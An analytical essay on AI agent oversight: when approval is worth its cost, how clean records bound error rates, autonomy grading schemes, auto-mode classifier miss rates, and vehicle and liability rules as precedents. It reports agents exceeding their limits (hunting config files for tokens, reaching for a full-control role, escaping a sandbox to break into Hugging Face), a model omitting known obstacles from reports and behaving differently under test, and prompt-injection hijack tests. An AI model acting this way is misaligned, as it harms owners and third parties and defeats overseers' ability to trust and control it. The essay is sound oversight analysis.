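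OpenAI's next release improved more in skill than in judgement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card's statement that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. If a model overreaches as often as its predecessor but succeeds more often when it does, the expected harm per task rises.

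For any one target, better judgement could eventually reduce harm more than greater skill increases it, because the chance of success cannot exceed 100%. GPT-6 Astra already succeeds every time on AISI's simulated network, so a successor that tried to attack that network half as often would do half the expected harm. But the successor might also be able to break into networks that GPT-6 Astra cannot, and any successful attack on those would add harm that GPT-6 Astra could not cause.

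## How to match autonomy to demonstrated competence

The owner of an agent usually can't improve its judgement, but can decide which of its actions need a person's approval. Approval is worth requiring when the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost:

p × c × L > R

As before, p is the probability of an error and L is the loss from an uncaught one. The share of errors the reviewer catches is c, and R is the cost of a review, including any delay.

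Suppose an agent gets 1% of its actions wrong, and a review costs $2 and catches 80% of errors. For an action that could lose $50, a review saves 0.01 × 0.8 × $50 = $0.40 on average, which is less than it costs, so the owner should let the agent go ahead. For the permanent deletion of data worth $100,000, a review saves $800 on average, so the owner should require approval. A review is worth its cost when the possible loss is more than $250. The agent is equally competent in both cases but should have different levels of autonomy, so its owner should set autonomy separately for each kind of action.

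A better agent needs fewer reviews. If its error rate fell to 0.1%, the break-even loss would rise to $2,500, but a $2 review of the deletion would still prevent an average of $80 in losses. The review would be worth its cost unless fewer than one in 40,000 deletions were wrong.

The owner can also reduce L by making actions easier to undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action can be undone depends on the tool and what it takes to reverse the action, not on who authorised it. If the storage provider holds deleted data for two days, a wrong deletion may waste only an hour's work, and the agent could reasonably delete without asking. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its 2026 framework for AI agents, recommends human approval at significant points, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of the human oversight.

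*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives an example of a software team that sets its agent's autonomy by type of work. The agent installs routine updates to outside code by itself, because automated tests and a security scanner check the result. For ordinary features, it has to ask about anything ambiguous and submit the finished work for review. For changes to the login system, a person must approve the plan and then review each step. The team writes these decisions down and revises them as it gains experience.

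Requiring too many approvals makes each one less useful. In Anthropic's test, paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If c is 5%, the break-even loss in the example rises from $250 to $4,000. An owner who requires approval for every $50 action therefore wastes money on those reviews and weakens the review of the $100,000 deletion. People may pay more attention to plans, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to run a single action. But plans also leave more room for differences of taste, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that users catch more errors in them.

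The rule compares averages, so a firm that could not survive a $100,000 loss should keep paying for reviews beyond the break-even point. L should also include losses to others, such as the car-rental firms that relied on PocketOS.

### What a clean record demonstrates

The owner has to estimate p from the agent's record. After *n* runs without an error, the owner can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, by the same reasoning as for deaths in driverless taxis. This upper limit is about 1% after 300 clean runs and about 0.1% after 3,000. One error in 300 runs raises it to about 1.6%.

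Letting the agent make the $100,000 deletion without approval would require an error rate below one in 40,000, which would take about 120,000 clean deletions to demonstrate. Few owners will have such a record. For rare and very damaging actions, reducing the possible loss is more practical than proving that the agent is reliable enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite an even stricter target from the US aviation regulator of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would take three billion clean hours to demonstrate in this way.

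The 3/*n* formula assumes independent runs. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in the material they read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. If those attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But they were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If all ten attempts at a scenario tend to end the same way, the test is closer to 72 observations, and the upper limit is about 4%.

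The formula also assumes that the agent and its work stay the same. After a model update, the old record is a reason for optimism, but the owner can't count its clean runs toward the new version's record. Feng and colleagues propose that an agent's certificate be renewed whenever its model, prompts, tools or environment changes, with a faster procedure for minor updates. Owners don't control every change, since other companies alter the services an agent uses. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating tests at regular intervals and under varied conditions.

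Evidence about one kind of work may not apply to another. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats sandbox results as evidence about the sandbox only, and does not count skill at analysis as evidence that an agent can act alone. For example, an agent that correctly identifies unused storage volumes in an analysis may still delete the wrong one.

An agent's average score can hide a weakness that appears when conditions change. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) set up an agent to follow one professional's methods and then gave it requests on a new topic. Its average quality score was only slightly lower than on familiar topics (0.930 compared with 0.957), but it scored just 0.77 for giving a clear and realistic next step. The test used about 40 prompts and an AI judge, so the uneven result matters more than the exact figures.

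An agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test is harder to assess. AISI suspected that signs of a simulation had affected GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. If so, even 3,000 clean test runs would not establish an upper limit on its error rate in real work. Real actions that a person checks before they take effect are better evidence, because the agent is doing its actual job. It might still behave differently once nobody is checking, so the owner should also audit a random sample of its unattended work. An audit comes too late to prevent an irreversible action, which is a reason to keep limits that don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

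### What schemes for grading autonomy require

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by how much the user is involved, from operator to observer. To have an agent certified at one of these levels, a developer would submit it to an independent body with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent acts at that level and no higher. This evidence can show that an agent asks for approval when it should, but not that it makes the right decisions when it doesn't ask.

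The "assisted evaluation" proposed by Feng and colleagues also measures competence. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, a user gives it more help in each round until it reaches the threshold. The amount of help it needed determines its level. Feng and colleagues don't specify the threshold. If it were 90%, an agent could get the highest level even if it destroyed data in the other 10% of tasks.

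Zheng and colleagues describe the five levels of permission in their company scheme as "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off". Reviewers choose a level at which the risk is acceptable, no higher than the agent's capability allows. If even the lowest level is too risky, the company has to redesign the application. The team expects most agents to stay at the lowest three levels, where a person carries out the work, approves the agent's actions or can usually reverse them.

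Several schemes from 2026 are more specific about evidence. *Soei* grades coding agents, and *Trust Before Autonomy* adapts Feng and colleagues' levels to agents that map disasters from satellite images. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* covers agents in business. Weber and Taneja grade each of an agent's skills separately.

| Scheme | What gets a level | Evidence needed for more autonomy |
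|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | An agent in a given environment | Independent tests that it stays within the level |
| Zheng and colleagues | An application | A capability rating and a risk assessment |
| *Soei* | An agent on one class of coding task | For work without step-by-step approval, every claim verified or flagged; for unattended release, also a signed record of origin and a log that others can replay |
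| *Trust Before Autonomy* | An agent for crisis mapping | Good results on past emergencies, then agreement with human analysts while working in parallel |
| Weber and Taneja | A single skill | A low and falling rate of human corrections, plus a person's authorisation |
| *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* | An agent in a business | More test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each level |

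Weber and Taneja give the most explicit rule for promotion. The share of outputs that people correct must be below a set limit and lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier. If the owner has a reliable way to score quality, enough of the outputs must also reach a minimum score. Taken literally, the rule would never promote an agent that never needed corrections, because its correction rate could not fall. Weber and Taneja also note that a low correction rate may mean only that the reviewer has stopped checking. They recommend planting known errors from time to time, which would also give the owner an estimate of c for the approval rule. Their pilot measured the quality of an agent's answers, not whether the promotion rule prevents accidents.

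*Soei* proposes lowering an agent's autonomy automatically if its results get worse, as do Weber and Taneja. This makes sense because the unnecessary reviews caused by wrongly demoting an agent are less harmful than the loss of a database, which could result from wrongly promoting one. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* also suggests waiting periods so that an agent doesn't keep switching between levels.

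A strict scheme can hold back agents because nobody has run the right tests. *Trust Before Autonomy* concludes that current evidence supports only the lowest two levels for crisis mapping. Nine of the 12 benchmarks it examined don't test whether an agent declines when it should, and none reports both how well agents decline and how often they succeed across repeated runs. No agent has therefore formally passed even the first gate, though some might be competent enough to.

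Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant if a person checks its work, but they consider it unacceptable as an autonomous system. They suggest that each organisation set its own minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sandboxed pilot to production. Because they treat safety as a separate hard limit, a high average could not make up for a poor safety score. They also warn that developers could game the metrics or use good scores to justify deploying too early.

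### Limits on what an agent can do, and how they fail

A sandbox works even if nobody notices the agent's mistakes, but many useful tasks need access to something outside it. Anthropic notes that people have to configure a sandbox for each new capability, and that giving the agent network access breaks the isolation. A skilled agent may also escape, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face.

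Narrow credentials limit an agent to certain resources or actions, but they don't help if the agent can find broader ones. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did. Agents can also create access that nobody wanted. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to use a role with full control of the account, but an automatic check stopped it.

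A spending cap works only if the payment system refuses payments beyond it. Knight Capital's limit was useless because nobody enforced it. Even an enforced cap lets the agent waste the whole amount, and it doesn't prevent losses that involve no payment, such as the discounts customers obtained from Anthropic's shop.

Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake, but it has to cover every way of deleting something, which Railway's did not. It also doesn't help if nobody checks before the delay ends, or if the agent overwrites data or sends it to a stranger.

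Backups can restore overwritten data if they are recent, complete and out of the agent's reach. PocketOS's most recent backups were within the agent's reach.

Confirmation prompts only work if people leave them on, but Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about a type of command. Some permissions are also much broader than they look. If a user lets the agent run any Python program, it can run nearly any command by writing a program that issues it.

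These limits fail for different reasons, so an owner can use one to cover for another. A backup on a separate account still works if an agent escapes its sandbox, provided the agent doesn't also find that account's credentials.

### How well automatic review works

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an action. The agent can read files and edit those in its project without this check, because reading changes nothing and developers can review edits through version control. Other actions go to a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about it and makes the final decision. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. After three blocks in a row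 or 20 in a session, the agent must turn to a person or stop.

The second stage makes auto mode less annoying but also less safe. Of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the fast filter alone would have wrongly blocked about 850, while the two stages together blocked about 40. But the share of real risky actions that got through rose from 6.6% with the filter alone to 17% with both stages.

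Whether the second stage is worth using depends on how much a dangerous action costs. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and each wrong block costs $2 in delay. Over 10,000 actions, the second stage saves about $1,620 in delays and lets through about one more dangerous action, so it is worth using if a dangerous action costs less than about $1,600 on average. A stricter filter would be better for actions that delete live data.

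The classifier's measured miss rate varies enormously between tests.

| Test | Size | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented attempts to send out private data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic made improvements | Not given | 7% |
| Commands inserted into testers' sessions | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real risky actions from Anthropic's own sessions | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests in running software systems | 128 | 81% |

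The first four figures come from Anthropic, though outside companies carried out some of the work. The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary mistakes, but it is based on only about nine missed actions, so the long-run rate could be from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since then.

The 81% comes from an outside stress test described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The test focused on cases where it was unclear what the user had allowed, which are hard for the classifier. Anthropic found that in most of its misses, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Many of the risky changes in the stress test were also edits to project files, which the classifier never sees. An owner whose agent can change a live system by editing its settings files should therefore not rely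 on the 11% figure.

Adding a human reviewer helped little in Anthropic's test. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Together they stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. But the testers missed most of the dangerous commands overall, so their results are a poor guide to what an expert would do with a live database. In the earlier example, a classifier that caught 89% of errors would reduce p from 1% to 0.11%. A reviewer who caught 80% of the remaining errors would still save $88 on the $100,000 deletion, while one who caught 5%, like the testers, would save about $6.

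Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports auto mode, but users chose their own settings and may have done riskier work when they approved actions manually.

### Driverless taxi permits as a precedent

California already grants autonomy in stages. The state DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that a company must test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the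 vehicle and its operation are safe.

The required mileage for light vehicles is too low to demonstrate safety by itself. If a system completes the 100,000 miles required across both phases without an injury crash, the 95% upper limit on its injury crash rate is 30 per million miles, about eight times the human rate of 3.77 that Waymo uses as its benchmark. Showing a lower rate than human drivers would take about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. The mileage requirement can therefore exclude only very bad systems, and the decision depends mostly on the safety case and the regulator's judgement.

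California's rules for autonomous vehicles leave a lot to the regulator's judgement. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, a safety case must cover at least 14 areas, and the regulator must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define. This lets the regulator consider evidence that a mileage count would miss, but companies can't know in advance how much evidence will be enough.

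A company also needs a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, including a change in the level of automation or the days of operation, and must meet further mileage and safety-case requirements. The regulator can limit a fleet's size, its speed, and where and in what weather it drives, or it can revoke the permit. During an emergency, local officials can tell a company to clear its cars from an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct them to leave.

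An agent's owner could copy this sequence by approving every action at first, then letting the agent work alone on a few tasks where mistakes can be undone, and later giving it wider access. But an agent's tasks vary more than miles of driving do. A thousand clean file edits are weak evidence that the agent will handle database deletions safely, so the owner would need to keep a separate count for each kind of action.

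### Uneven competence and competition

One objection is that an agent's competence varies unpredictably even between similar tasks, so success at some is weak evidence of success at the next. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks varied in this way.

If the tested tasks are a random sample of the agent's real work, the 3/*n* limit applies to its average error rate over that work, however unevenly the errors are spread. Suppose an agent always fails at one type of task, which makes up one in 200 of its jobs. It has about a 22% chance of doing 300 jobs without encountering that type, but its overall error rate of 0.5% is still below the 1% limit (3/300). The limit stops applying if the mix of work changes and that type becomes common. Owners can't always foresee such a change, so they should keep sampling the agent's work and keep the potential loss low for tasks it hasn't done before.

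Competition is harder to deal with. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Those customers may differ in other ways, but a company that believes the figure has a reason to grant autonomy before it has the evidence. The evidence for routine actions is fairly cheap, since 3,000 reviews at $2 each cost $6,000. But an agent that takes 10,000 actions a year would need almost four months to build up that record, and a company that replaces its model every few months would have to keep starting over.

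Competition also tempts owners to ignore losses that fall on others. If a wrong deletion costs the agent's owner $200 and the owner's customers $99,800, an owner who counts only the $200 will conclude that a $2 review isn't worth it. The approval rule gives the right answer only if somebody makes the owner count the whole loss.

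## What each kind of harm implies for deployment rules

Liability law can make an owner consider other people's losses. An owner who must compensate customers for a wrong deletion has a reason to pay for a $2 review that would otherwise seem wasteful.

Liability works well for harms that shrink as capability grows, because the cheapest ways for an owner to avoid paying damages, such as adding a review, using a more competent agent or allowing a period to undo actions, also reduce the harm. It does less to reduce harms that grow with capability, and even less when several systems together cause a loss without any of them making an error.

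### Harms that shrink

A small firm may be unable to pay a $100,000 claim, so liability works better if owners must carry insurance. Insurers can also pool evidence from many firms. No small firm has the 120,000 clean deletions needed to justify letting an agent delete $100,000 of data without approval, but 400 firms with 300 each have enough together, if they use the same agent in similar ways. An insurer could then offer lower premiums to firms whose agent has a good record, or whose storage holds deleted data for two days.

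Regulators can also set a performance standard, which limits the harm per task and lets developers decide how to meet it. Human performance is the obvious baseline. Police records provide one for driving, but few companies know how often their staff make mistakes such as deleting the wrong database. A human baseline for agents would therefore need records of people's mistakes as well as the agents' mistakes.

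Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which Rabanser and colleagues sent to the US standards agency NIST, repeats their advice on minimum reliability scores and regular retesting. It also recommends incident reports, modelled on aviation's anonymous system, that record the kind of failure, such as inconsistent behaviour or misplaced confidence. The submission cites IEC 61508, an industrial standard that requires more dangerous failures to be less probable, which in effect limits the product of p and L.

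Regulators can allow wider use as evidence accumulates. In July 2026 NHTSA exempted Zoox's driverless taxis from parts of eight vehicle standards. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) reports that the agency can expand Zoox's operating permissions as its technology matures. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) gives the limit as 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

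### Whether to wait for near-perfect cars

A strict performance standard can cause deaths if it delays a system that is already safer than people. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated this effect for driverless cars in a study summarised in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). They compared futures in which Americans could buy the cars early with futures in which regulators delayed them.

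| | Early release | Delayed release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Across 500 scenarios with different assumptions, early release always saved more lives in the long term, and usually in the short term too.

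Very few of the lives saved by releasing self-driving cars early depend on the first cars being 10% safer. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that are 10% safer drove 5% of all miles, they would save about 185 lives a year (37,000 × 0.05 × 0.1). If cars that are 90% safer drove 80% of miles, they would save about 26,600. Early release saves more lives because it puts the much safer cars on more of the roads sooner.

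The result therefore depends on early release speeding up improvement and adoption. RAND explains that its model does not predict how fast the cars will improve or spread, because users enter those assumptions themselves. Waymo's record is partial evidence against the idea that developers need mass release to improve. Its cars already had about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after only 7.1 million driverless miles, though the company had tested for years with safety drivers. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of a driverless-vehicle company, and states that he had no influence on the study.

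Kalra herself thinks the best time for release is probably somewhere between the two policies. She warns that a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry and lead to more deaths than waiting would. Later events support a milder version of this worry. Cruise stopped driverless operation in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but Waymo kept expanding.

Early deaths also raise a question of consent. A cyclist hit by an early driverless car did not choose that risk, and might have been unharmed if humans had been driving. Human drivers also put cyclists at risk without their consent, so the objection is strongest if driverless cars increase the risk to some group. A regulator could require fewer crashes overall and no added risk for pedestrians or cyclists. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians suggests that it does not add to their risk.

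A 10% advantage is also hard to verify. To show it with 95% confidence, a fleet must drive far enough for human drivers to have had about 245 crashes. The fleet would be expected to have 24.5 fewer, which is just more than the variation due to chance (1.645 × √220.5 = 24.4). For fatal crashes, at the human rate of 2.2 vehicles per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take more than 50 years at Waymo's current pace. For injury crashes, at Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 per million miles, it would have to drive only about 65 million. A regulator who wanted to admit slightly safer cars would have to rely on injury data and assume that deaths follow the same pattern.

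### Harms that grow

Wide use is a poor way to gather evidence about dangerous abilities. If 3,000 honest customers use an agent without incident, their experience doesn't show what it could do for a thief. So developers need to test for these abilities before release.

A more capable model makes harmful attempts more likely to succeed, so improving the product does not remove the hazard. Rules can reduce the number of attempts by restricting who may use a model and for what. Stronger security at likely targets makes success less likely, and containment limits the damage. Developers also need containment during tests, because a rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face.

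Liability gives weaker protection here. A developer worth $10 billion goes bankrupt whether it causes $10 billion or $100 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to prevent the additional $90 billion.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the researchers behind the Princeton reliability study, doubt that controls on the model can do much against misuse. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a persuasive email. The model writing it has no way to detect whether the user will send it to customers or to scam victims. They want the main defences to be downstream of the model, such as email filters and secure browsers, and point out that defenders also need capable models to find weaknesses in their own systems.

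This is a good argument against relying on a model's refusals but a weaker one against restricting access, because a developer that checks who its users are does not need the model to infer their intentions. The developer can also give security teams early access so that they can fix weaknesses before everyone else gets the model.

### Harms from interaction

Certifying each part of a system isn't enough to certify the whole, because small errors accumulate when parts rely on one another's output. A system can also fail even when every part works as its owner wants, as happened in the trading crashes.

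Driverless cars can cause trouble at emergencies through individual mistakes or through their interactions with each other. According to *Green Lights And Red Flags*, NHTSA warned developers in July 2026 of a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. Some cars drove into emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. A more competent car would make these mistakes less often. But if cars from three companies each stop cautiously on the same narrow street, they can block an ambulance even though none has made an obvious mistake.

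Rules for the whole system would have to cover what happens when many cars stop or call for help at once. Regulators could require joint exercises with fire departments, enough remote staff to handle a citywide power outage, and a way to clear every company's cars from an area. A bill introduced in Congress after NHTSA's warning would require coordination procedures, emergency hotlines, and the ability to keep cars out of marked areas.

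### Where the rules conflict

An owner can limit an agent's dangerous abilities by keeping an older, weaker model, but must accept its mistakes. In the tests described earlier, Claude Mythos Preview took destructive actions far less often than Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-6 Astra completed unrequested attacks far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. These comparisons involve different companies' models, but a single upgrade could bring both changes.

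In an invented example, an upgrade cuts accident losses by $2 per task but makes the agent able to break into other companies' networks, and each break-in costs $10 million on average. The upgrade reduces expected harm only if it adds fewer than one break-in per five million tasks. The owner would need about 15 million tasks without a break-in to demonstrate that, which is too many to complete in time. If the work doesn't require access to outside networks, blocking that access would keep most of the benefit and remove most of the new risk.

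Safety rules can also make systems more alike. If a regulator allowed only the safest driving software, cars would crash less often but would all share the same faults. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about limiting powerful AI to a few companies. When many products depend on one model, a weakness in that model affects all of them.

Better screening for misuse can make accidents worse. A model that could read a user's emails and search history could judge the user's intentions more accurately, but it could also leak that data by mistake.

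The conflict is sharpest over open release, in which a developer lets anyone download and run a model. Narayanan and Kapoor favour it because it spreads defensive tools and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology. They concede that it could also make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and that restrictions that would help control such an AI could make ordinary risks worse.

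### What existing vehicle rules cover

US crash reporting rules cover road accidents involving driving systems, a harm that shrinks as those systems become more capable. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to driverless cars and Level 2 driver assistance if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before a crash. Companies have five days to report a crash in which anyone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist is hit. For driverless cars, they must also report crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, and many minor ones. The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

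The order took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, published in May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged for now and make it a permanent regulation later. It declined to collect mileage or near-miss reports. NHTSA considers the order an early warning of defects rather than a way to compare companies, and it can request mileage when it investigates. That is reasonable for finding faults, but a performance standard needs a crash rate, which can't be calculated from the data the order collects.

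Two proposals in Congress would go further. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026) describes a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act that would replace the order with a national database and require quarterly reports of miles "in revenue service". The definition of that phrase would matter because nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California had no rider. Excluding those miles while counting every crash would almost double Waymo's apparent crash rate.

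The BUILD America 250 Act would create a standard for driverless trucks. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) reports that a House committee approved it 62 to 2 in May. The transport department would have two years to write a rule requiring manufacturers to show that their trucks are at least as safe as human-driven ones. According to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, manufacturers would certify their own trucks, and courts would still decide who pays after a crash. Congress seems not to have settled the matter by mid-November, when Wilson's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026) reported on a campaign against the transportation bill.

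The United States still has no national performance standard for automated driving. In June NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles (Mondaq, *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). In July it began funding a three-year project to gather data for a standard. Its October proposal concerned the vehicles' lights (The Legal 500, *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives*, 2026).

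Britain has chosen a stricter baseline than the average human driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a standard that excludes drunk and reckless ones. Nobody has measured how often careful and competent drivers crash, but on Waymo's figures they would have to crash less than a fifth as often as average drivers to match its injury record. The government aims to have the whole Act in effect in the second half of 2027.

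### Whether ordinary agent accidents fall between the rules

The EU's revised product liability directive treats software as a product, so a person harmed by defective software can claim compensation without proving negligence. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Only individuals can claim, and the directive covers the loss of personal data, such as family photographs, but not data used for professional purposes.

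The EU's AI Act addresses both harms that shrink as AI becomes more capable and harms that grow. Systems for certain purposes, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure, count as high-risk and must be accurate, robust and open to human oversight. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

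Narayanan and Kapoor object to classifying whole areas of work as high-risk, because risk can vary more between tasks within an area than between areas. An insurer, for example, may use AI to decide claims or only to read scanned forms. Classifying by area can also miss serious risks, since a database deletion can be very damaging even in a business that isn't on any list of high-risk areas.

AI developers' own thresholds focus on harms that grow with capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also focuses on catastrophic risks, including chemical and biological weapons. Both policies are voluntary. When Anthropic rewrote its policy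 in February 2026, it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

| Rule | Status in November 2026 | Main concern | Would it cover the PocketOS deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash reporting | In force | Shrinking harms on roads | No |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Law, but not fully in effect | Shrinking harms on roads | No |
| EU product liability directive | Applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Shrinking harms to individuals | No, it was business data |
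| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Mostly shrinking harms | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | In force | Mostly growing harms | Probably not |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds | Voluntary | Growing harms | No |

These rules mostly don't cover ordinary agent accidents. A company that loses its database can still sue for negligence or breach of contract, but software contracts often limit what a supplier has to pay. The Princeton submission identifies a similar gap in American security guidance, which deals with attackers but does not fully address agents that fail without being attacked.

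If owners bear most of the loss, they have good reason to prevent it, which could justify the gap. That justification is weaker when the loss falls on others, like the car-rental firms that could not find their bookings. The gap also means that nobody knows the error rate. Compulsory reporting of serious losses and of the number of actions an agent took would cost far less than licensing every agent and would show whether stricter rules were necessary.

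### Whether accidents should come first

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to focus on resilience, meaning society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could reveal whether it is. In their view, an AI would have to perform well on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important decisions, so one that took instructions too literally would fail early.

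The best argument for their priorities is that much of what they recommend would help against whichever kind of harm turns out to be worse. Early warning systems, incident reports and whistleblower protection are useful against both clumsy and skilled agents. The July break-in partly supports these priorities, because better isolation and monitoring, both ordinary security measures, might have prevented it.

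OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which counts against the view that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. People also don't always extend trust gradually. For example, users gave GPT-5.6 full access to their computers soon after its release.

Redwood Research guesses that the probability of AI takeover rises steeply as AIs become more capable, which suggests that present accidents could be a very poor guide to future risk. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such probabilities are personal judgements with no comparable past events to support them, and that forecasters' figures often differ by orders of magnitude. Their criticism of the numbers is fair, but the concern doesn't depend on the numbers. Nobody would have predicted from a record of deleted files and mistaken purchases that GPT-6 Astra would succeed on AISI's defended network,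 where GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed.

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to promote open releases cautiously and be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected. But nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so tests for dangerous abilities have to come before an open release.
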